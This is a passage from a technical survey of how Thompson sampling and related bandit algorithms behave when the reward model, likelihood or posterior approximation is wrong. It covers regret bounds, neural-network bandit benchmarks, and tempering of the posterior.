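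D(p) = (H − L) · ( w − (H + L)/2 + (c − b) · p ).

If c is below b, the seller underestimates how strongly buyers react to price. The drift is then lower at the high price than at the low one, which allows the self-defeating regime but rules out the self-confirming one. If c is above b, the reverse holds. Uniform dominance can occur in either case, depending on the true intercept.

Suppose the seller believes the slope is 1 and the intercept is either 12 or 8, so it charges 6 or 4. The table shows the results for two example demand curves.

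| True demand | Price | Demand the models predict | Actual mean demand | Price the data support | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − 2p | 6 | 6 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| 15 − 2p | 4 | 8 or 4 | 7 | 6 | 28 |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 6 | 6 or 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4 | 8 or 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 22 |

On the first demand curve, the drifts are −4 and +4. The seller charges each price half the time and earns 23 per period on average, although it could earn 28 by always charging a price of 4. On the second curve, it settles on one price permanently and earns either 27 or 22.

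The endless price changes depend on the seller having only two intercepts to choose from. Dai and colleagues point out that with a continuous range of intercepts, a seller who maximises expected revenue reaches a stable equilibrium even though the slope is still wrong. On the first demand curve, that seller would charge 5 and sell 5 units. These sales match an intercept of 10, for which the best price is again 5. The seller would earn 25 per period, more than the average of 23 but less than the 28 it could earn at a price of 4.

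### More than two models

With M models, the learner tracks M − 1 log-odds, each comparing one model with a fixed reference model. Each arm has a drift vector with M − 1 entries. The expected change in the log-odds in a round is a weighted average of these vectors, where each arm's weight is the total posterior probability of the models that recommend it.

Dai and colleagues first check whether any belief that gives every model positive probability makes the average drift vector zero. If zero lies outside the convex hull of the drift vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them, no such belief exists. In that case, the log-odds keep moving in some direction, and at least one model's probability goes to zero.

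If a balance does exist, it can be stable or unstable. In the two-model examples, zero lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and also between 0.3 and −0.2, but only the first pair keeps pulling the belief back. For larger classes, Dai and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions:

- **Angle condition.** Let S* be the balance point and ξ(S) the expected change at log-odds S. If the inner product ⟨ξ(S), S − S*⟩ is negative everywhere except at S*, the drift always points back towards the balance, and the belief fluctuates forever.
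- **Spectral condition.** Let G be the matrix whose columns are the models' drift vectors minus the reference model's vector. If all eigenvalues of (G + Gᵀ)/2 are negative and the noise is small relative to the drift, the belief fluctuates forever. If they are all positive, again with small noise, the learner eliminates at least one model.

For two models, G is the number D₁ − D₂. It is −0.4 in the example with endless swings and +0.5 in the one where the learner locks on. With more models, the eigenvalues can have mixed signs, and the spectral condition is then inconclusive. The angle condition is hard to check in advance because the drift depends nonlinearly on the belief.

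Once the learner has effectively eliminated a model, the same tests apply to the remaining ones. The learner can therefore end up certain of one model or keep moving among a few forever. Dai and colleagues calculate that a balance among all M models has probability 2^(1−M) if the entries of the drift vectors are independent and symmetric around zero. That is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. They conclude that a learner with a large class will usually eliminate most of its models. But the calculation doesn't apply when there are more models than arms, because some models then recommend the same arm and share a drift vector.

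Eliminating models doesn't necessarily reduce regret. Suppose a third model, predicting 0.28 and 0.3, is added to the earlier example with true means of 0.4 and 0.2. It is closer to the truth than both original models on both arms, so the learner becomes certain of it. But it predicts a higher reward for arm 2, so the learner plays that arm and regret rises from 0.05 to 0.2 per round. If the third model instead predicted 0.3 and 0.1, the learner would also become certain of it, but average regret would fall to zero, because this model ranks the arms correctly even though its predictions are only about as accurate.

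### Linear models with a bounded error

Learners in large bandit problems often use a linear model with d features for each arm. Suppose some weights predict every arm's true mean reward to within ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, asked how much reward a learner must lose because of this error.

They analyse an algorithm that repeatedly tests a carefully chosen set of arms and discards those that look clearly worse than the best. With k arms whose means lie within 1 of each other, its regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

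√(dT · ln(kT)) + ε · √d · T · ln T.

The ε term grows in proportion to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is about ε√d per round, or 0.03 for ten features and an error of 0.01. Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm, including Thompson sampling, can improve much on this rate in the worst case when the number of arms is similar to the number of rounds.

A search problem shows why small errors can be so harmful. A space with enough dimensions contains a huge number of vectors of length 1 that are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose each arm has one of these as its feature vector, and one arm has reward 1 while all the others have reward 0. If the weights equal the winning arm's features, the linear model predicts 1 for that arm and nearly 0 for the rest. The model can therefore be almost right whichever arm is the winner, so the features don't help the learner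 find it. With an error of 0.1, about 11,000 features per arm are enough to hide the winner among a million arms. The learner then has to try half a million arms on average, even without any noise.

The difficulty depends on how close to the best arm the learner wants to get. For some feature sets, finding an arm within δ of the best takes at least

½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

trials. With 1,000 features and an error of 0.001, getting within 0.002 of the best arm can take about 2 × 10¹³ trials. If the learner accepts a loss of 0.092, Lattimore and colleagues prove that about 7,700 well-chosen arms are enough for every feature set.

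The factor √d comes from extrapolation. The estimate for an untested arm is a weighted sum of the rewards from tested arms, so their errors can add up. A good choice of test arms limits the total error to roughly ε√(2d). This factor does not appear in ordinary prediction problems, because the error is averaged over cases like those in the training data. A bandit learner instead looks for the arm with the highest estimate, which may be one of the few arms where the model is most wrong.

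*Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* (2020) proves a guarantee of this kind for a modified Thompson sampler. The modification increases the spread of the sampler's draws by an amount that depends on the size of the error, ε, so the user must know ε in advance. The regret bound then includes a term of order d · ε · T, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.01, this term is about 0.1 per round instead of 0.03. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not show that Thompson sampling performs worse.

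### Large errors that do no harm

These guarantees are for the worst-case arrangement of errors across the arms. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2023) look for problems in which a linear learner finds the best arm even though its reward estimates are far off. They presented the final version at AISTATS in 2026.

In one of their examples, two arms have true means of 20 and 18. The model has one feature, equal to 3 for the first arm and 1 for the second, so it predicts means of 3θ and θ. No value of θ brings the larger of the two errors below 8.5, although the true means differ by only 2. Without noise, the least-squares estimate of θ is always a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, whatever mix of arms the learner has played. The estimate is therefore positive, and the model always correctly ranks the first arm higher.

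The same features would fail if the true means were 18 and 20. Every fit would still give a positive θ, so the learner would choose the first arm although the second is better. These cases can't be told apart by the size of the error.

For each set of d arms whose features determine the weights, the model can be fitted exactly to the arms' true means. Banerjee and Gopalan's general condition is that every one of these fits ranks the truly best arm first. Any least-squares fit to noiseless data is a weighted average of the exact fits, so it also ranks that arm first. The learner's own choices then cannot produce a misleading data set, as they do in the self-confirming and self-defeating regimes.

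When rewards are noisy, the condition must still hold after small changes in the means. Under this stronger condition, Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order √T for two algorithms, ε-greedy and LinUCB. In round t, ε-greedy picks a random arm with probability 1/√t and otherwise plays the arm with the highest estimated reward. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate and plays the arm with the highest total. The rate does not depend on the size of the model's error. They do not analyse Thompson sampling.

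In the example with three drug doses, suppose Thompson sampling models the success rate as a straight line in the dose, with a normal distribution over the intercept and slope. A sloping line is highest at one end, so the learner never plays the middle dose. If the true success rates are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, it loses 0.3 in expected reward every round compared with the middle dose.

If the true rates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the best line misses by 0.125, compared with 0.15 in the first case. This error is still larger than the 0.1 gap between the two best doses. But a line through any two of the three points slopes upwards, so Banerjee and Gopalan's condition holds. Thompson sampling also finds the best dose here, because it only compares the low and high doses, and a straight line can match both of their means.

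In this example, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for Thompson sampling to succeed. Suppose the low, middle and high doses have rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. A line through the middle and high doses slopes upwards, so it wrongly predicts that the high dose is best. Thompson sampling still learns that the low dose is best because it never collects data on the middle dose. On this problem, it succeeds exactly when the best dose is at one end.

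Another approach limits the error separately for each arm. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors on arms that are much worse than the best one. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, sketches why certain algorithms that favour uncertain arms, as LinUCB does, have logarithmic regret if each arm's error is less than half its gap. The model must therefore be exactly right about the best arm, whose gap is zero. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example with means of 20 and 18, the learner succeeds even though the model cannot meet this condition. If the model matches the first arm exactly, it predicts 6.7 for the second, an error of 11.3 on an arm with a gap of 2.

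### Thompson sampling with the wrong curve

The clearest experiments on Thompson sampling with wrong mean rewards are in an earlier version of Dai and colleagues' paper. Dai (2025) simulated a learner that chooses a number, such as a price, and assumes the average reward is a quadratic function of it. In one experiment, the true average reward followed two straight lines with different slopes. In another, it followed a parabola but was lower in a narrow band around the peak. The runs lasted up to 20,000 rounds.

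In the experiment with the dip, the most probable parameter values did not converge to a single point, and different runs could approach different values. With a correct model, the estimates converged. Average regret over 50 runs levelled off at a positive constant in the dip experiment, so total regret grew linearly. The dip probably acts like the self-defeating regime, because the learner infers a peak inside the band from data outside it, then goes there and finds low rewards.

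Dai still calls the algorithm's performance relatively robust, because average regret stayed fairly low even though the parameter estimates were wrong. This may be good enough for a seller who only needs a reasonable price for a limited time, but the loss does not shrink with more data.

The same paper proves that posterior probability concentrates exponentially fast on a "pseudo-truth set" of models. Every model outside the set must fit worse than some model inside it, by a fixed margin, whatever the learner does. In the two-model examples with means of (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), each model fits one of the arms better, so the set contains both and the theorem rules out neither. The paper also derives a constant upper limit on average regret, but any learner with bounded loss per round satisfies such a limit.

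## Approximate posteriors and neural networks

The learners so far could compute the exact posterior under their assumptions. A learner whose reward model is a neural network can't, because no formula gives the posterior over the network's thousands or millions of weights. It has to sample from an approximation instead, which adds error beyond any mistake in the prior or likelihood.

### A small error that never goes away

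Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask whether Thompson sampling still works if the approximation stays close to the exact posterior in every round. They measure closeness by α-divergence. For an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

D_α(p, q) = ( 1 − ∫ p(x)^α · q(x)^(1−α) dx ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

As α approaches 1, the α-divergence becomes KL(p, q), and as α approaches 0, it becomes KL(q, p). KL(p, q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to something possible under p, while KL(q, p) is infinite if q gives positive probability to something impossible under p. Variational inference, a common method for neural networks, looks for the q with the smallest KL(q, p).

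Phan and colleagues prove that for any α, even a tiny constant error can cause linear regret. When α is above 0, this can happen because the learner explores too much. Their construction takes the exact posterior, divides the probability that the better arm is best by a number r slightly above 1, and adds the probability this removes to the worse arm. The table shows the results for coins A and B with r = 1.1. In every row, the approximate learner flips B in about 9% of rounds.

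| Exact probability that B is better | KL(p, q) | KL(q, p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.095 | 2.2 |

KL(p, q) never exceeds ln 1.1, or about 0.095, however certain the exact posterior becomes. The learner can therefore keep flipping B in 9% of rounds forever, which adds up to a regret of about 9,100 over a million rounds. More generally, an error of ε in KL(p, q) allows a regret of at least Δ(1 − e^(−ε)) per round. KL(q, p) keeps growing here, so bounding it would eventually rule this behaviour out.

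When α is below 1, the approximation can instead keep the learner from ever playing the better arm. Suppose a Gaussian learner with a standard normal prior for each coin has never flipped A but has flipped B enough times to establish that its rate is 0.5. The exact posterior gives A a 31% chance of being better. An approximation that gives this possibility zero probability has a KL(q, p) of ln(1/0.69) = 0.37. A learner using it never flips A, so the exact posterior for A and the approximation error stay the same, and the learner loses 0.1 in every round. In Phan and colleagues' version, the prior makes the difference between the arms independent of the worse arm's mean, and the error can be as small as one likes if the prior favours the worse arm strongly enough.

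### When forced exploration repairs it

A simple remedy for under-exploration is to pick an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ in round t and otherwise use the approximation. Phan and colleagues prove that for α ≤ 0, average regret per round then tends to zero if pₜ tends to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite. This holds for any constant error, however large. Their proof covers independent normal priors with normal rewards of known variance, and some exponential families with bounded parameters.

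The forced rounds make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. If KL(q, p) is bounded, the approximation must then concentrate there too, as the last column of the table suggests. Forced rounds don't fix the problem for α above 0, because the over-exploring learner already has plenty of data on both coins.

The theorem gives no rate, and the choice of pₜ matters a lot. Suppose KL(q, p) may be as large as 1.5 and B's rate is already known. The worst approximation this allows never chooses A until the exact probability that B is better falls below e^(−1.5), or 22%, which takes about 15 flips of A. With pₜ = 1/t, a million rounds contain only about 14 forced flips, half of them of A, and reaching 15 flips of A takes trillions of rounds. With pₜ = 1/√t it takes about 240 rounds, and the forced flips of B add a regret of about 100 over a million rounds. (This is an illustrative calculation,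 not a published result.)

Phan and colleagues also simulated two arms with normal rewards, with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior favoured the worse arm. One learner multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 and another by 0.3. Across 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, both had higher regret on average than exact Thompson sampling. Forced exploration at rate 1/t helped only the learner with the narrow posterior.

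That learner also did much better when it chose arms from a posterior that exact Thompson sampling had updated. Much of the harm therefore came from the data it had failed to collect. The same pattern appeared on a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, both for variational inference and for ensemble sampling, which draws from a small set of models instead of the full posterior.

### Why the Gaussian learner on coins escapes

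A Gaussian learner's posterior on coins also differs from the exact Beta posterior in every round, and the difference doesn't fade. With σ² = 1, KL(p, q) for the pair of coins settles at about 0.65 after many flips of both, because the Gaussian posterior has about four times the variance of the Beta posterior. In Phan and colleagues' construction, an error of that size can make a learner flip the worse coin in 48% of rounds forever.

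The Gaussian learner's regret is still logarithmic because its means converge to the true rates and its posteriors keep narrowing, so it flips B less and less often. By contrast, Phan and colleagues' over-exploring learner keeps flipping B with a fixed probability, whatever the data.

Even among Gaussian learners, the one with the smaller divergence can have the larger regret. With σ² = 0.1, KL(p, q) settles at about 0.55, which is smaller than with σ² = 1, but the learner is overconfident and its expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.31. The learner with σ² = 1 is too cautious.

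The same holds in Phan and colleagues' simulation. A learner that multiplies a Gaussian posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 is in effect multiplying the prior and noise variances by 4.5². By Fan and Glynn's formulas, its plays of the worse arm grow like 162 · ln T, which is a large number but still logarithmic. If the learner multiplies by 0.3 instead, its regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.91. A guarantee for an approximate posterior therefore has to depend on more than its distance from the exact one.

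### The 2018 comparison

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) ran the first large comparison of approximate posteriors for neural networks in contextual bandits, where the learner sees some features before each choice. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. They built most of the problems from real data sets and ran each one 50 times. The table gives the regret of seven methods at their default settings, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

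| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact posterior, fixed noise variance | 6.1 | 7.6 | 34.4 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| Linear, approximation minimising KL(q, p) | 9.5 | 7.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 58.6 |
| Linear, approximation minimising KL(p, q) | 17.7 | 51.3 | 95.5 | 9.6 | 58.6 |
| Linear, exact posterior, learned noise variance | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
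| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Network with variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| NeuralLinear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |

The first three rows use the same linear model, so they show the effect of approximation alone. Both approximations ignore correlations between the coefficients. The one that minimises KL(q, p) reduces performance only slightly, but the other does almost as badly as random choice on Covertype. This second approximation keeps the full uncertainty of each coefficient but draws them independently, so it often produces combinations of values that the data rule out. Phan and colleagues describe this kind of over-exploration.

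Variational inference did poorly with neural networks. To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues applied the same training method to a linear model, for which they could also compute the best variational approximation exactly. Training for too few steps did far more harm than the approximation itself. In ordinary prediction, one can train until the uncertainty estimates stop changing, but a bandit learner has to act before then.

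NeuralLinear avoids this problem. It trains a network in the usual way, then uses the last hidden layer's outputs as features in a Bayesian linear regression with normal noise. The regression has an exact posterior. The method did especially well on the wheel bandit, a synthetic problem in which a safe action gives a reward of about 1.2 and one of four others gives about 50, but only in a rare outer region of contexts. Its regret on this problem was almost ten times lower than the greedy network's. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the most robust methods measured uncertainty exactly, "possibly under the wrong model assumptions".

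### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer samplers have not given neural Thompson sampling a clear lead. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) tested Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network's weights move around the posterior. They compared it with a network that usually plays greedily and sometimes picks at random. The Langevin sampler had lower average regret on three of six classification data sets and higher on the other three. Its regret was 7,594 on Covertype, against 4,629 for the mostly greedy network, and 210 on Shuttle, against 372. Anand and Liaw suggest that ordinary training already adds enough noise for exploration on many of these tasks.

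The strongest recent results on tabular data come from other kinds of model. *BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian sum of decision trees with a Gaussian likelihood. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer pretrained on many synthetic data sets to imitate Bayesian prediction. The table shows average regret in the *PFN-TS* experiments, which ran for up to 10,000 rounds with five repetitions. NeuralTS draws each action's reward from a normal distribution centred on a neural network's prediction.

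| Method | Adult | MagicTelescope | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFN-TS | 1,499 | 998 | 37 | 681 |
| BFTS | 1,549 | 1,477 | 56 | 108 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 1,785 | 2,083 | 494 | 640 |
| NeuralTS | 2,985 | 2,031 | 1,712 | 429 |

NeuralTS is sensitive to tuning, so its figures should be read with some caution. When Deng and colleagues reran it on Mushroom, its regret was 789, compared with 115 in the paper that introduced the method.

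BFTS does well even though its sampler hasn't converged. A standard convergence diagnostic, which should be close to 1, had medians between 1.19 and 1.90 across the synthetic problems. Running four chains instead of one did not reduce regret, and longer runs helped only slightly. On one nonlinear problem, BFTS's 95% intervals contained the true mean reward 94.4% of the time. Thompson sampling needs a good estimate of the uncertainty about rewards, and a learner can have one even if it samples tree structures poorly.

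PFN-TS has to extract that uncertainty from a model that predicts individual rewards. It measures how much the predicted mean changes as the model is given more of the past data. When Tan and colleagues skipped this step and instead drew a predicted reward for each action, performance was substantially worse. The two coins show why. A learner that has both rates exactly right but compares simulated flips, breaking ties at random, chooses B 45% of the time forever because the spread of its draws never shrinks.

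The method is unstable on Shuttle, where most actions return only zeros for many rounds. Predictions then barely change, and the uncertainty estimate can be very inaccurate. Similarly, a bootstrap learner can stop choosing a coin after it lands tails once.

Tan and colleagues prove a regret bound that adds a penalty for approximation to the regret of exact Thompson sampling. If εₜ is the largest total variation distance between the approximate and exact action probabilities in round t, the penalty is at most

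Σₜ (T − t + 1) · εₜ

when expected rewards differ by at most 1. As in Simchowitz and colleagues' bound for wrong priors, one different choice can affect all the rounds that follow. A constant error of 0.001 over 10,000 rounds gives a penalty of about 50,000, five times the largest possible regret. The bound is therefore useful only if the approximation improves quickly.

### Gaussian errors in deep Q-learning

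In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action in a game or other environment. It learns from temporal-difference errors, the gaps between its estimate for an action and the reward it receives plus its estimate of later reward. Bayesian versions usually assume that these errors are normal. *Priors Matter* tests that assumption in 19 environments. The study trained agents for 50 million steps, collected 8,192 errors per environment and compared them with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. The test rejected normality in every environment.

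With that many errors, a test can detect deviations too small to matter, but the histograms also differ greatly in shape between environments, even after they are rescaled to the same mean and variance. Choosing a better σ² would therefore not fix the likelihood, and no single alternative shape would suit all the environments.

Changing the prior helped more reliably. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the study replaced the normal prior on the weights with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation. This improved performance on four simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting and no retuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks from other environments improved it further. Most of the improvement was in agents that sampled from the posterior. Performance changed little for agents that used only the most probable weights, which is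 an extreme form of tempering the posterior.

The study then gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent in the same game. With this more accurate likelihood, the agent learned nothing in Asterix and did significantly worse in every game than agents with only the improved prior.

One reason is that the likelihood is also the loss function that trains the network. The fitted distribution for the game Breakout has a very sharp peak, which makes optimisation difficult, and early in training the errors are much more spread out than this distribution predicts. Another possible reason, which also explains why the Laplace likelihood failed with two arms, is that a likelihood fitted to errors pooled over many states may not be highest at the correct mean in each state, whereas squared error targets the mean.

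### Separating the likelihood from the approximation

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 measures how much a wrong likelihood hurts performance separately from the effect of a poor approximation. *Priors Matter* comes closest, since it changes the likelihood while keeping the sampling method fixed. But the new likelihood also made training harder, so the result does not show how well a properly trained agent with an accurate likelihood would do.

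Researchers can isolate the effect of the approximation more easily, by generating rewards that match the assumed noise. In one of Anand and Liaw's tests, rewards were a linear function of 40 features plus normal noise, so the likelihood was correct. The Langevin sampler had a regret of 129. A version that saved computation by estimating each step from part of the data had a regret of 19,237, with very large variation between runs. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) also uses normal rewards in its wheel-bandit test, so the noise has the right shape.

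Evidence on the effect of a wrong likelihood alone is mostly indirect. Anand and Liaw also tested 0-or-1 rewards with 50 arms and 20 features, where the probability of a reward was a logistic function of the features. Linear Thompson sampling, which wrongly assumes that expected reward is linear in the features and that noise is normal, had a regret of 180, while the Monte Carlo samplers ranged from 185 to 963. The differences among the best methods were small compared with the variation between runs, but the wrong model with an exact posterior was at least competitive.

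Riquelme and colleagues' two linear learners allow a cleaner comparison of noise variances because both have exact posteriors. Learning the variance instead of fixing it cut relative regret on Mushroom from 6.1% to 2.4%, made almost no difference on Covertype and slightly increased regret on Jester. However, the learners' priors also scale differently with the noise. Both likelihoods are Gaussian, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the likelihood's shape.

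Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian likelihood is wrong for 0-or-1 rewards, but their main experiments do not include a Bernoulli likelihood. A direct test would run the same model and sampler with each likelihood and train both until their uncertainty estimates settle. Without that test, it is unclear whether NeuralTS's high regret on these data sets comes from its noise model, its approximation or its training.

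## Changes that make Thompson sampling tolerate a wrong model

A user who doubts the noise model can give each reward less weight in the learner's updates, or can replace the likelihood with one that assumes less about the rewards. Both changes can protect a learner that keeps a separate belief about each arm, but they lead to more plays of worse arms or more computation. Giving each reward less weight does not help if the model class excludes the arms' true means.

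### Tempering the likelihood

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α.

Each reward then counts as only α rewards. For a Gaussian likelihood, a reward r contributes the factor exp(−(r − m)²/2σ²) to the belief about the mean m. Raising this factor to the power α gives

exp( −(r − m)² / (2σ²/α) ),

which is a Gaussian likelihood with variance σ²/α. A learner that assumes σ² = 0.1 and uses α = 0.4 therefore behaves exactly like one that assumes σ² = 0.25, the value that is safe for every pair of independent coins. The user still has to judge the size of the noise. With σ² = 0.01, the same protection requires α = 0.04.

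With a flat Beta prior, the tempered posterior after h heads and t tails is Beta(1 + αh, 1 + αt). After 60 heads and 40 tails, its standard deviation is 0.067 with α = 0.5, compared with 0.048 without tempering.

*Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) tested this learner on two coins with rates of 0.60 and 0.58. They ran each setting 2,000 times, with 5,000 rounds per run. Dividing their regret by the 0.02 gap between the rates gives the number of flips of the worse coin.

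| | α = 1 (no tempering) | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 27.2 | 33.7 |
| 95th percentile of regret | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Mean flips of the worse coin | 1,360 | 1,690 |
| 95th percentile of those flips | 4,100 | 2,950 |

Tempering increased regret in typical runs and reduced it in unlucky ones, and the regret distributions with and without tempering cross near the 80th percentile. The Bernoulli likelihood was correct in this experiment, so it did not test whether tempering protects against a wrong noise model.

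Tempering leaves the prior at full strength, which makes a wrong prior harder to correct. The learner that starts coin A at Beta(30, 70) waits as long for its first flip of A as it would without tempering. With α = 0.5, it then needs 400 flips instead of 200 to raise its estimate for A to 0.5. When Jaiswal and colleagues gave the learner a misleading prior, tempering raised its mean regret, although moderate tempering lowered the 95th percentile of regret from 89 to about 74.

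They also prove that, for a fixed set of arms, regret is at most

Σ Δᵢ · ( 9(r₀ + 1) · ln T / (C(α) · Δᵢ²) + (2r₀ + 3)/2 ), with C(α) = D · (1 − α) · min(2α, 1 − α) / 16.

Here r₀ depends on the prior and α, and D depends on the reward model. For N arms, the worst-case regret is of order N + √(NT ln N / C(α)). C(α) is largest at α = 1/3, is 44 times smaller at α = 0.9, and falls to zero as α approaches 1, so the theorem gives no bound for ordinary Thompson sampling (α = 1). In the simulation, mean regret was lowest without tempering, so C(α) comes from the method of proof and is a poor guide to choosing α.

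The bounds cover many priors whose posteriors have no simple formula, but they assume that the model family contains the real reward distribution. For a Gaussian learner on coins, the argument for tempering is that it is equivalent to using a larger σ². For example, tempering with α = 0.1 raises a σ² of 0.1 to 1, so Agrawal and Goyal's theorem for unit variance applies if the prior is standard normal.

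### Why linear models need stronger tempering

When actions share d features, the amount of tempering in the standard proofs depends on d. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, point out that theorists have long widened the posterior in these models to make their proofs work, and show that tempering produces the same algorithm as this widening.

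The proofs need a draw to rate the best action at least as high as its true value with a probability that does not shrink as d grows. But the learner's estimate for that action can be too low by about √d posterior standard deviations. If we ignore constants, an ordinary draw makes up the difference with a probability of only about exp(−d/2), which is 0.7% for 10 features and 10⁻²² for 100. Setting α = 1/d widens the posterior by a factor of √d and keeps the probability roughly constant. With α proportional to 1/d, Jaiswal and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

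d^(3/2) · √T · ln T.

For a fixed α, their bound grows exponentially with d.

They also show that this much tempering has an unavoidable cost. In their example, each of the d coefficients is either +μ or −μ, the noise has variance 1, and the learner chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each coefficient. The best action matches the sign of every coefficient, and each wrong sign loses 2μ per round. If μ = c · √(d/T), each drawn sign is wrong with a probability of at least roughly Φ(−c√(αd)), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The regret is then at least of order

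c · d^(3/2) · √T · Φ(−c√(αd)).

With 100 features and c = 1, the probability of a wrong sign is about 0.16 for α = 1/100, even at the end of the run. Choosing c to maximize the expression gives a lower bound on regret of order d · √(T/α). The learner's regret is what it would be if the noise had a standard deviation of 1/√α, which is 10 for α = 1/100.

This result also assumes that the model is correct. Without tempering, Zhu and colleagues' Bayesian bound for a correct Gaussian prior grows only like d√T, up to logarithms and a fixed burn-in. The tempered bound has an extra factor of √d, but it holds for every fixed set of coefficients, including ones that the prior makes unlikely.

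### Tempering in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of an unknown function with as few noisy evaluations as possible. It usually models the function as a Gaussian process, a joint normal distribution over the function's values at all inputs. The search concentrates its evaluations near the best point so far, and the model can become overconfident there. In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) temper the model, again replacing σ² with σ²/α.

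In their illustrative run, the function has two equal peaks of height 0.929 on the interval from 0 to 1, and each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Three searches started from the same five random points. Each then evaluated the point most likely to beat the highest posterior mean by a small margin. After ten iterations, the best observed values were:

| α | Best observed value |
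|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.817 |

The value of 0.968 is above the function's true maximum because it includes noise, but the search with α = 0.1 had come near a peak. Halving the weight of the data made almost no difference. This example illustrates how overconfidence can trap a search, but it is only weak evidence about Thompson sampling because it is a single run of a search rule that makes no random draws.

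Li and Luo prove regret bounds for related search rules with a fixed α. Stronger tempering, meaning a smaller α, reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but another part limits how much the bound can improve. They also propose lowering α when prediction errors are larger than the model implies, and raising it again as the errors approach the size the model implies. They have no finite-time regret bound for this adaptive version.

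Such a rule may not work for every pair of coins. If a learner assumes σ² = 0.1, its squared errors on coin A average about 0.24 once its estimate is accurate. Matching the model to these errors gives α ≈ 0.42, close to the safe choice. But matching fails for the coins that land heads 99% and 98% of the time, because even their correct variance is too small.

### Exploring more than the model requires

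Fan and Glynn propose a similar change to KL-UCB. Their version divides the KL divergence in the algorithm's index by 1 + b, for some b above zero. With a Gaussian model, the index becomes

sample mean + σ · √(2(1 + b) · ln t / n).

This is the same as assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ², so the matching change to Gaussian Thompson sampling is to temper with α = 1/(1 + b).

When the rewards are normal with variance σ², the modified algorithm plays the worse arm about (1 + b) · 2σ² · ln T / Δ² times in expectation. The probability that it plays that arm more than x times falls roughly like x^(−(1+b)). Raising b from 0 to 1 doubles the exploration and cuts the rough chance of spending most of a 10,000-round run on the worse arm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Once b is at least 1, the standard deviation of regret no longer grows like a power of T.

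With the thinner tail, the algorithm can tolerate some error in the model. Fan and Glynn prove that expected regret stays logarithmic for any independent rewards with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance (1 + b)σ². A user who thinks the real variance could be up to three times the assumed variance can therefore choose b = 2 and accept three times as much exploration.

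Extra exploration also helps when rewards come in streaks. In the earlier coin example with the strongest streaks and a gap of 0.10, multiplying exploration by 1.75 raises the tail exponent of Bernoulli KL-UCB from 0.58 to just above 1. Stuck runs then no longer make expected regret grow like a power of T.

Fan and Glynn checked the trade-off in simulations with two normal arms, a gap of 0.1 and runs of 7,000 rounds. For b = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the measured exponents approached the predicted −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75. They then tested autoregressive rewards with correlations of up to 0.45 between successive rewards, choosing b for a target exponent of −1.1. The strongest correlation required 2.9 times the usual exploration. The tails were slightly thinner than the target in every case, although no theorem guarantees this for such rewards.

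These results are for KL-UCB. As before, only the lower bounds on the tail carry over to Gaussian Thompson sampling.

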